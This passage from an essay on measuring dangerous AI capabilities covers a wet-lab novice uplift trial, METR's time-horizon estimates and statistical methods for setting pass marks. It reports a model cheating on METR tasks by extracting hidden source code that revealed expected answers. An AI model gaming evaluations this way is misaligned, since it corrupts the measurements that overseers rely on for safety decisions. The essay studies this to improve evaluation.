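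Developers can then move to harder tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes "bottleneck" assessments, which check whether an AI system can supply a skill that experts think an attacker would need to cause severe harm, and "threat simulations", in which people carry out a large part of a simulated threat with and without AI. Anthropic had supported what it called "an extensive wet-lab trial", meaning one where people handle physical materials. This appears to be the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which had been published six days earlier.

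Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The 77 in the AI group could use the internet and the leading language models of summer 2025, without the developers' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

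This null result doesn't rule out a large benefit from AI. In planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of about 2.1, which is still inside the interval. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But it estimated the absolute success rate much more precisely. The exact 95% interval for 4 out of 77 has an upper limit of about 12.8%. If the danger level had been a 20% success rate among novices like these, the trial would have been good evidence that the systems of mid-2025 were below it, even though it could not settle whether AI helped.

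Some results suggested that AI did help somewhat. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

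The effect in the laboratory was small even though AI systems were already outscoring most experts on written tests of the same field. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask next or recognise a wrong answer. Participants may also have drawn too little help from the AI. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though heavier users did no better on the one task where the researchers could check.

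A trial with real users has its own validity gap. A METR researcher notes in an essay (METR, 2026) that many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and that other companies might need months to build tools that make an AI system more useful. Either delay could make the trial's result too low. The result could also be too high, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

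Grading also affected the results. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the records of one task, in which participants had to choose materials before doing the practical work. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with the right choice, but many of them had requested several options, only some of which were correct. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their final attempt. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29. Practical skill therefore looks like less of an obstacle than it did in the original analysis, and bad advice from the AI looks like more of one. The recount does not change the trial's main result, but it changes what to expect from later systems, because better advice is easier to supply than practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues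 found that AI systems from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes in the original advice.

### What a high correlation with reality guarantees

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier systems while it was running. METR proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year to validate the cheaper tests that developers can repeat for every release. Researchers usually summarise such a validation with the correlation between test scores and real results. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, worked out what that correlation guarantees about decisions.

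Suppose K candidate systems attempt a set of tasks, once for real and once in a cheap test, and r is the correlation over all the pairs of results. Someone then uses the test scores to choose one candidate for each task. The loss is the average shortfall in real success rate compared with the best choice on every task. Knowing only r and K, that person has a guarantee of any kind only if

1 − r² < 2.92/K.

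Otherwise the loss could be total, with the test always picking a candidate that fails where another would have succeeded. A correlation of 0.9 sounds high, but it guarantees nothing once there are fifteen candidates. (The formula is slightly generous here. Viola's exact calculation stops at fourteen.)

The reason is that a correlation depends on squared errors. Take two candidates whose real success rates on a task differ by g. Moving both test scores to the midpoint produces a tie, which may then go the wrong way. This adds only g²/2 to the squared error but loses g in success rate, so small errors do a lot of damage for their size. With T tasks, a correlation of r leaves room for a total squared error of at most K × T × (1 − r²)/4, because rates between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4. If the errors are spread evenly over the tasks,

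g ≤ √(K(1 − r²)/2).

With five candidates, guaranteeing a loss below 5 points requires a correlation of about 0.9995. None of the 51 correlations that Viola collected from eleven papers on robot evaluation guaranteed a loss that small. The highest, 0.995, allowed a loss of 14.4 points.

This bound is the worst-case loss across every set of test scores with the reported correlation, including many that no real test would produce. For one robot simulator with a correlation of 0.785, Viola used the full table of results and found that the correlation allowed a loss of up to 44.7 points, while choices based on the simulator actually lost 1.2. The actual loss is occasionally large, though. It was 41.5 points for another simulator, which had a correlation of 0.45.

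Viola views the mean maximum rank violation more favorably. This statistic measures how large the real differences are between candidates that the test ranks in the wrong order. The loss from choosing task by task is at most K times its value. But it compares candidates only within each task, so even a perfect value cannot show which candidate has the best average.

A capability threshold requires still more, because the question is whether one AI system is above a fixed level. A correlation can't show this, since it stays the same when every test score shifts by the same amount. Suppose five systems have real success rates of 17%, 22%, 27%, 32% and 37%, and a test scores each of them 15 points too low. The correlation is 1, but the system with a real rate of 27% scores 12%. To estimate the validity gap, an evaluator needs the paired real and test results themselves, which Viola recommends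 publishing.

### Rival theories of capability

Deciding what counts as an error requires some view of what a test should measure. Jo and Wilson begin with a program that detects a rare disease. Its purpose is clear, so its developers know to count missed cases and false alarms among the patients it will serve. But a question on a general benchmark may require memory, language and several kinds of reasoning at once, and nobody has agreed what a higher score should mean. Jo and Wilson therefore want evaluators to state a theory of capability before they interpret a score.

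The same answers lead to different conclusions under different theories of capability. Jo and Wilson tried four theories on seven language models and eight tasks. The simplest treats capability as the average score. Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams, treats it as a hidden ability and gives more credit for success on hard questions. One language model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the one with easier questions. The other two theories divide capability into separate skills. When Jo and Wilson added "world knowledge" as a skill, estimates of social reasoning rose, because missing knowledge could now explain some of the failures. They don't claim that any of the four theories is correct. They ask evaluators to publish what a higher score means, what structure they assume in the tasks, which conditions they average over or hold fixed,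 and whether their conclusion holds under another theory.

They consider the objection that a safety test only has to predict real outcomes, whatever it measures. This has some force for capability thresholds, since the danger level in the running example is a success rate and not a hidden trait. But prediction needs a record of past outcomes, and severe harms are rare. Where there are too few past outcomes, evaluators have to rely on a theory, whether or not they state it.

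Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to choose between theories statistically, using the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 sets of reasoning problems. A standard method from psychology found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the problem sets shared. Kearns considers it largely a proxy for model size. An alternative method that allowed for size and put the scores on a different scale found three substantial factors. However, changing the scale without allowing for size gave almost the same three, so the change of scale seems to explain most of the difference between the two results. The alternative also predicted results on unseen problem sets with a smaller average squared error than its main rival (1.156 against 1.473), but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.64).

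Work like this checks whether tests of the same ability agree and tests of different abilities do not. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the same idea to 56 benchmarks. Such comparisons can expose a test that measures the wrong thing, but they cannot measure the validity gap because they use only test data, not data from real use.

### Where a range of −3 to +15 points could come from

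In the running example, the AI system scores 12% and its real rate may be anywhere from 9% to 27%. Ignoring sampling error, an evaluator could arrive at that range by combining a companion test, stronger elicitation and expert judgement. For example, the system might score only 10% on a companion test with the same kinds of work in messier, more realistic conditions, but solve 19% of the original tasks with much stronger elicitation. Experts who did not write either test might judge that at most a tenth of real attempts involve kinds of work that neither test covers.

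The success rate on the work that the tests cover is then between 10% and 19%, and the rate on the rest could be anything:

lowest real rate = 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 0% = 9%

highest real rate = 0.9 × 19% + 0.1 × 100% = 27.1%.

After rounding, the gap runs from −3 to +15 points. About 8 of the 15 points at the upper end come from the tenth of the work that the experts estimated was missing, so new tasks covering that work could narrow the range. If those tasks showed that the system succeeded at no more than 30% of the missing work, the highest possible real rate would fall to about 20%.

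Each input to the range could be wrong. If the missing share were a fifth instead of a tenth, the top of the range would be about 35%. If an outsider found a way to raise the score on the original tasks to 30%, the top would be 37%. A flaw that both tests share, such as a lenient grader, would not show up in the comparison between them. The range also goes out of date when someone builds better tools for the same AI system.

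Expert judgement was inaccurate in the one case where a large trial has tested it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the laboratory results before they came out. The median forecast of the AI group's success rate was 27%, but the actual rate was 5.2%. The median was 16% among superforecasters, who have a track record of accurate predictions, and 40% among specialists in the field. Even a range covering the medians of every group of forecasters would have missed the result. These errors were on the cautious side, but future errors may not be. Parry and colleagues note that AI progress on benchmarks has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

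A record of past gaps would be a better basis than opinion. If an evaluator had measured the gap for m earlier AI systems, and the next one were no different in kind, the chance that its gap would exceed all the earlier ones would be 1/(m + 1). That chance falls to 5% with 19 systems, which is also the minimum Viola derives for a dependable 95% guarantee about a new candidate. Few evaluators could run 19 trials of the kind Hong and colleagues ran, although METR notes that adding another AI system to a trial is straightforward once the participants are in place. The next system is also usually different in kind, because developers build it to do things the earlier ones could not.

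## How far reasonable changes of analysis move a result

Few evaluators have a record of past validity gaps, but any evaluator can repeat an analysis with different choices and see how far the result moves. METR has done this in public with its time horizon, a widely quoted measure of what AI systems can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. (It is not the length of time the system can work unaided. AI systems usually finish these tasks much faster than people do.)

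### From passes and failures to hours

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Most of the tasks have timed attempts by skilled people, and METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no usable timing, it uses an expert's estimate. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times.

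An AI system typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t).

Here t is the human time for the task, while h and β are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each AI system. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The same two numbers give the 80% horizon:

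80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Both figures come from METR's data file, and together they imply a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, the curve gives Opus 4.6 a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task, 91% for a 15-minute task and 37% for a 30-hour task.

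METR computes its confidence intervals with a three-stage bootstrap. The procedure draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve to the resampled data and repeats the process. The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Drawing whole families accounts for the dependence between related tasks, as clustered standard errors do.

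The interval has often been about a factor of two in each direction. For Opus 4.6 it is much wider, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this is because the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, the lengths of the very long tasks are more often guesses, and the best systems already solve most of the available tasks.

### Changing one assumption at a time

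In March 2026 METR published a detailed check of how much its results depend on its own analysis.

| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a regularisation mistake | Up to 20% lower for recent systems | Generally higher |
| Using a different success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent systems | Up to 100% higher |
| Using only the private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | Lower for most recent systems |
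| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent systems | Little change |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the best systems, but anywhere from 0 to 60% | Perhaps 20% higher, but anywhere from 0 to 50% |

Only the regularisation problem was a plain error. Regularisation is a penalty that discourages extreme fits, and METR had set it so high that every curve was too shallow. For a capable system, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from the 14.5 hours METR first reported to 12 hours.

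The choice of curve matters because AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks. METR's fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% is penalised ten times as heavily as a failure on a 50% task, so a few such failures can flatten the whole curve. METR showed this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better than the real one, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

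METR tried eleven alternative analyses, including curves with thicker tails, a cap of 99.5% on the chance of success, and methods that assume almost nothing about the curve's shape. For Opus 4.6, the results varied by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% level and 2 at the 80% level.

METR tested which curves predict best by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and comparing its predictions with the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with a single slope for all AI systems did best on both measures of error. By METR's figures, that curve puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours, though METR's data file still listed 12 hours in October.

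Removing the public tasks lowered METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that the drop shows how far a handful of tasks can move an estimate, rather than contamination. Only 34 of the 228 tasks are public, and nearly all of the effect came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning research problems. Opus 4.6 solved four of them in at least 86% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, solved none of those four more than 50% of the time. Contamination could produce such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and Opus 4.6 was also strong on similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

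METR was least sure about the task lengths. It estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are probably overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this inflates the horizons of the best systems. METR added more noise, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with no noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is uncertain, though, because adding about as much noise as the data already contained sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

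METR concluded that the results of reasonable alternative analyses generally stay inside the bootstrap interval, which is fair for changes made one at a time. But when METR combined the noise correction with the private tasks, the estimates for Opus 4.6 from four curves ranged from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes, right at the bottom of the published interval.

### What the interval counts as sampling

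METR considers the choice of tasks more important than any choice of analysis, and argues that the bootstrap already accounts for it. This is partly right. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, which means much of the interval's width was ordinary sampling error.

But the bootstrap, too, assumes randomly sampled tasks. METR has no rigid criteria for selecting them, and METR thinks that the new tasks in January probably came from a slightly different distribution. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The old interval for that GPT-4 started at 4.0 minutes. One such miss among the seven systems that METR compared would be unremarkable if all the tasks had been new, but METR had kept 155 of the old ones.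 (It also changed the software that runs the tests, which it thinks explains relatively little.)

Some of the interval is therefore model uncertainty that METR counts as sampling error. For example, the horizon is lower in bootstrap samples that happen to include few of the five RE-Bench problems, which helps explain why dropping the public tasks leaves Opus 4.6 inside the interval. But how much weight such problems deserve depends on what the horizon should measure, and the bootstrap uses the weights in the current mix of tasks. If METR had ten times as many task families in the same proportions, the interval would shrink by about two thirds on a logarithmic scale, but the extra families would not help establish whether those proportions were right.

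The interval leaves out other sources of uncertainty. Bootstrap samples can't include kinds of work that the suite lacks, and METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The interval is also calculated as if the choice of curve and the recorded task lengths were correct. A different curve moves both the estimate and its interval. With an error of a factor of two each way, an estimate of 12 hours has an interval of 6 to 24 hours, and if an equally defensible curve gives 8 hours, its interval is 4 to 16 hours. An evaluator who can't choose between the curves should consider the full range of 4 to 24 hours, even though each estimate is well inside the other's interval.

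### What outsiders found in the same data

Statisticians outside METR have since found larger effects. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They instead estimated a single curve for all AI systems from the data. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. On this estimate, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

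Their two versions predicted held-out families better than the single-slope logistic curve on all twelve measures they used. For some systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals, but for the strongest systems the methods gave nearly the same estimates. METR had also tried flexible curves, but it fitted one to each system separately, which probably left too little data for each.

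The 80% horizon is less stable. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modelled how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length, and got an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes for a leading system that METR put at 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model of their own had roughly doubled METR's 80% figures for recent systems. The statistician's best guess was that the two models disagreed because Moss had included tasks whose lengths were only expert estimates, so errors in the estimates looked like real differences in difficulty. If so, much of the more than tenfold gap between the two models comes from a decision about data handling that few people would think to list as an assumption.

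Some corrections raise the 50% horizon. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths, because people often fail for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took these failures into account, and horizons rose by 28–47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of the best horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is reassuring for estimates of how fast AI is improving, but a threshold decision depends on the length of the horizon, which is more sensitive to these changes.

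### Where the measure stands

By May 2026 the best AI systems were nearly too capable for the suite to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the system could do.

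Later that month, METR found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating. The model cheated more often than any public system METR had tested in the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The choice of scoring rule changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, compared with a factor of 1.5 across all the alternative curves for Opus 4.6.

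For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself. On November 20 it published a revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, AI systems had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

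Longer tasks should raise the ceiling, but they are harder to time, so noise in task lengths may well become a bigger problem. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may not keep rising linearly beyond the current range. If it doesn't, a logistic curve will not reveal the change.

### Averaging the analyses or reporting their range

An evaluator can follow METR's example with any test, preferably before seeing the new system's results. The evaluator first lists every analysis they would defend, including rules for excluding tasks and for scoring suspected cheating. Twelve curves, two sets of tasks and three treatments of task length make 72 combinations, and someone who chooses among them after seeing the results can usually find a convenient answer. The evaluator then runs every analysis on the list and drops any that predict held-out task families clearly worse than the rest. Whole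 families have to be held out because a curve can appear to predict a task well if it was fitted to a near copy.

This comparison rarely singles out one statistical model. In Moss's analysis, four growth curves fitted past results about equally well, but a steady exponential reached a 125-year horizon in mid-2032 on average, and an accelerating curve reached it at the end of 2029. Held-out data can only test predictions within the range they cover, while the evaluator often cares about a system at the edge of that range.

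One option is to average over the surviving analyses, which the statistician David Draper advocated in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995). Each analysis gets a weight, which is the probability that it is the right one, and

total variance = average variance within the analyses + variance between their estimates.

Suppose two curves give estimates of 12 hours and 8 hours, each with a 95% interval that extends a factor of two either way, and the evaluator weights them equally. On a natural-log scale, the variance within the analyses is 0.125 and the variance between them is 0.041. The averaged estimate is 9.8 hours, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.4 to 22 hours. More tasks would reduce the variance within the analyses, but they would reduce the variance between them only if they brought the two estimates closer together or showed that one curve was wrong.

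Averaging assumes that at least one analysis on the list is approximately right and that the weights are meaningful. Equal weights favor whichever kind of analysis was tried most often. Four of METR's eleven alternatives are variants of the logistic curve, so equal weighting would give that shape more than a third of the total weight.

The other option is to report the full range, here 4 to 24 hours. This needs no weights, but it still assumes that one of the analyses is close to the truth, and a single unusual analysis can widen the range a lot. The range also doesn't show which values are more likely.

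When the weights would be guesses, reporting the range is more honest than averaging. Suppose the AI system in the running example solved 12 of its 100 tasks properly and cheated on another five. The evaluator doesn't know whether it could have solved those five without cheating. Counting them as failures assumes it could not, and gives an upper limit of 18.7%. Leaving them out assumes it would have done about as well on them as on the others, and gives 19.7%. Counting them as successes assumes it could have solved them all, and gives about 24%, which is above the danger level. An average of these limits would depend on an opinion about the five tasks, whereas the range shows that those tasks need another look.

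Neither option deals with faults that all the analyses share. Each estimate can be written as

estimate = true value + shared error + error peculiar to that analysis.

Any error that two estimates share cancels out when they are compared, so they can agree closely however large that error is. After METR corrected for noise, four curves for Opus 4.6 gave estimates between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, much closer together than before. But all four used the same noise estimate, and if that was too high, their results were probably all too low. They also used the same tasks and graders. Metavert cites a METR report from May 2026 in which reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. If such false successes go unnoticed, they raise the estimate from every curve.

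Only information from outside a test can reveal errors that all analyses of the test share. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated 80% horizons with those that OpenAI and Google report for real work inside the companies, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. These ratios don't measure METR's own error, because the extrapolations start from a different capability index and the companies' work is messier than METR's tasks. But fitting more curves to METR's 228 tasks would not have revealed a discrepancy of this kind.

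## Turning both uncertainties into a pass mark

An evaluator who has put limits on the validity gap must combine them with the sampling error to get a pass mark. Econometricians have studied problems like this since about 1990 under the name partial identification. A quantity is partially identified when unlimited data from a given source would narrow it to a range but not to a single value. The usual example is a survey that some people refuse to answer. If 80% of the population would respond, and 30% of those would say yes, then between 24% and 44% of the whole population would say yes, depending on the views of the other 20%. Interviewing ten times as many people would not narrow that range.

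The evaluator first works out what range would remain with unlimited data, then estimates its two ends from the available data and adds an allowance for sampling error to each. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, notes that the two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. An evaluator who merges them into a single error bar can't tell which remedy would help.

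### How far to extend the ends of the range

In the running example, a validity gap of −3 to +15 points gives an estimated range of 9% to 27%, with a standard error of 3.2 points at each end. Researchers used to extend such a range until it would contain the whole identified range 95% of the time. Here that means extending it by 1.96 standard errors at each end, which gives an interval from 2.6% to 33.4%.

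*Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) proposed an interval that contains the true value 95% of the time, which is easier than containing the whole range of possible values that often. Imbens and Manski write that the choice between the two intervals depends on the application, and a decision about safeguards depends on the true value. That value can be close to only one end of a wide range. If it is at the top, the interval misses it only when the estimate comes out much too low, because the bottom of the interval is too far away to matter. The whole 5% risk of error can then go to the top end, which requires 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. Since nobody knows which end the true value is near, both ends use 1.645. In the example, the interval shrinks to 3.7% to 32.3%.

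This reasoning fails when the range is narrow, because the interval can then miss on either side. If the range had no width at all, adding 1.645 standard errors would cover the true value only 90% of the time. Imbens and Manski therefore let the multiplier, C, depend on the width:

Φ(C + width ÷ standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. C is 1.96 for a range of zero width, 1.77 when the width is half a standard error, 1.68 at one standard error and 1.65 at two. The range in the example is more than five standard errors wide, so C is 1.645 for all practical purposes.

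The width is fixed at 18 points here, but an evaluator may have to estimate it. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that Imbens and Manski's general result depends on an unstated assumption that the width is estimated unusually precisely, and proposed another interval for cases where it isn't. This problem could easily arise in capability testing. If the top of the range came from a second run with stronger elicitation, in which the system solved 19 of 100 tasks, that count would have a one-sided upper limit of about 26.6%. Allowing for a tenth of real work that the test leaves out would raise the top of the interval to about 34%.

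*Misspecification in Econometrics* (Armstrong, 2025) describes the same approach for wrong assumptions of any kind. The researcher loosens the original assumptions until they are defensible, calculates the largest bias possible under the loosened assumptions, and adds it to the allowance for sampling error. The result depends on how the researcher loosens the assumptions, so calling a conclusion "robust" means little unless the researcher also states which departures from the original assumptions it is robust to.

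### The pass mark for the 100-task test

An evaluator who wants a pass mark runs this calculation backwards. Real rates of 20% or more are dangerous, and the system that is hardest to catch has a real rate of exactly 20% and a test rate of only 5%, because its gap is the full 15 points. A pass mark that stops this system 95% of the time will stop every other dangerous system at least as often. In the normal approximation,

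pass mark = danger level − largest upward gap − 1.645 × standard error.

With 100 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 points at a test rate of 5%, the hardest case. The pass mark is 20 − 15 − 3.6 = 1.4%, so the system may solve at most one task. Exact binomial probabilities give the same limit, since a system with a test rate of 5% solves one task or none in 3.7% of such tests, but two or fewer in 11.8%.

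The exact calculation gives these pass marks for larger tests:

| Independent tasks | Pass mark with sampling error only | Pass mark with a gap of up to 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 (13%) | 1 (1%) |
| 1,000 | 178 (17.8%) | 38 (3.8%) |
| 10,000 | 1,933 (19.3%) | 463 (4.6%) |
| Unlimited | approaches 20% | approaches 5% |

The system that scored 12% passes if the evaluator considers only sampling error. It fails if the evaluator also includes the gap, and it would fail on a test of any size if it kept scoring 12%.

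Extra tasks still help a developer whose system is weak. A system with a test rate of 3% has a real rate of at most 18%, so it ought to pass, but it would pass only 19% of the time with 100 tasks, compared with 94% of the time with 1,000.

A test can also be too small for any score to pass. With a 15-point gap, the evaluator has to show that the test rate is below 5%, which takes at least 59 independent tasks even if the system fails them all. A hundred tasks in 25 groups of four would not be enough if the system always solved all or none of a group. Kaur proves more generally that, for any limit on the number of trials, there is a rate of harmful outputs below which finding none is uninformative, however varied the prompts are. If the gap could be 20 points or more, no score could pass, whatever the size of the test.

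The evaluator should fix the gap before seeing the score, just as *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators agree on capability thresholds while designing an evaluation and not debate them during it. Once a system has scored 12%, everyone can work out that it passes if the gap is below 1.3 points, and someone will probably argue for a gap that small.

The formula also assumes that the same 15 points apply to systems that score near the pass mark. An evaluator who estimated the gap on a system that scored 12% would need a reason to think the same gap holds for one that scored 1%. Better elicitation might add 7 points to the first score and hardly anything to the second, or it might remove a single obstacle that made the weaker system fail almost everything.

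### Guard bands in metrology

Metrologists, who study measurement, have long had standard terms for this problem. JCGM (2012), a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, calls the limit on the true value a tolerance limit and the limit on the measured value an acceptance limit. The space between them is the guard band. In a capability evaluation, the danger level is the tolerance limit and the pass mark is the acceptance limit. With 100 tasks and a 15-point gap, the guard band is 19 points wide, with 15 for the gap and about 4 for sampling error and rounding.

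Many inspections use no guard band. Under this rule, called simple acceptance or shared risk, an item passes if its measured value is within the tolerance limit. An item measured right at the limit has about a 50% chance of actually being outside the tolerance. One international standard uses a default guard band of twice the standard uncertainty, u, which limits the chance of wrongly accepting an item to 2.3% if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution.

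That calculation treats systematic errors differently from the way partial identification does. JCGM uses a probability distribution to describe everything known about the true value, so u covers both random and systematic effects. Suppose an evaluator did the same and treated every gap from −3 to +15 points as equally likely. The average gap would be 6 points, with a standard deviation of 5.2. At a score of 3%, the sampling error is 1.7 points. Combining the standard deviation and the sampling error as the square root of the sum of their squares gives a u of 5.5, and the pass mark is 20 − 6 − 2 × 5.5 = 3%.

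Three successes would now be acceptable instead of one, because this method rests on the assumption that the gap and the sampling error are seldom both at their worst. That assumption would be reasonable if past measurements had shown how gaps are distributed. But if the gap for this kind of system is 15 points, a system exactly at the danger level would solve three tasks or fewer in 26% of tests, about eleven times the nominal 2.3%.

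Guard bands can also favour the item under inspection. In JCGM's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2%. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. An evaluator who would impose strict safeguards only on clear evidence of danger would use the lower end of the gap, where the real rate is 3 points below the test rate. The test rate would then have to be above 23%, and showing that with 100 tasks would take at least 31 successes. Scores from 2 to 30 are therefore inconclusive, and how to treat them depends on who has the burden of proof. JCGM calls the choice of limits a business or policy decision and does not try to settle it.

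AI developers already use similar buffers, but mostly to allow for growth in capabilities between tests, which would be necessary even if every test were perfectly accurate. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers set "safety buffers" as an amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or a number of months, then look for a pass condition showing that a system is at least that far from the capability threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework whose "alert thresholds" flag that a system may reach a critical capability level before the next assessment.

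An evaluator who needs both margins has to subtract both. If the real rate could rise by 3 points before the next test, the test rate has to be below 20 − 3 − 15 = 2%. Showing that takes 149 tasks with no successes, so no score on the 100-task test would be low enough.

### More tasks or a better test

Survey researchers have long had to choose between more data and better data. In 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey reviewed Alfred Kinsey's study of male sexual behaviour, which many people had declined to take part in. They concluded that it was worth spending far more to persuade one person who had refused than to interview one new person, because a new interview reduces only the sampling error, while persuading someone who had refused also reduces how large the bias could be.

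Dominitz and Manski (2017), in *More Data or Better Data?*, put both effects into one formula. Suppose someone has to estimate an average outcome between 0 and 1, and some outcomes are unobservable. A reasonable estimate is the midpoint of the estimated range:

estimate = P(observed) × average of the observed outcomes + ½ × P(unobserved).

They judge it by its maximum regret, where regret is the loss compared with the best possible decision. When the loss is the squared error, this is the same as the largest mean squared error of the estimate:

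maximum regret = ¼ × [P(observed)² ÷ N + P(unobserved)²],

where N is the number of observed outcomes. The first term is the sampling variance in the worst case and shrinks as N grows. The second is the square of half the width of the range, and N does not appear in it.

Suppose an evaluator can't test 20% of the relevant tasks. With 100 tasks, the worst root-mean-square error (the square root of the formula) is 10.8 percentage points. With 10,000 tasks it is 10.0, and adding more tasks can't bring it below that. Halving the untestable share to 10% would reduce the worst error to 6.7 points with only 100 tasks.

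Many evaluators would instead report the plain score, in effect assuming that the system would do as well on the untestable tasks as on the others. Manski notes that the plain score always has a larger maximum regret than the midpoint when the two kinds of task may differ arbitrarily. Here its worst error would be 20 points, nearly twice the midpoint's.

Dominitz and Manski also work out when to pay for a better test. If each observed outcome costs c₁ on the cheap test and c₂ on the complete one, the complete test has the smaller worst-case error whenever the budget is above

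[c₂ − P(observed)² × c₁] ÷ P(unobserved)².

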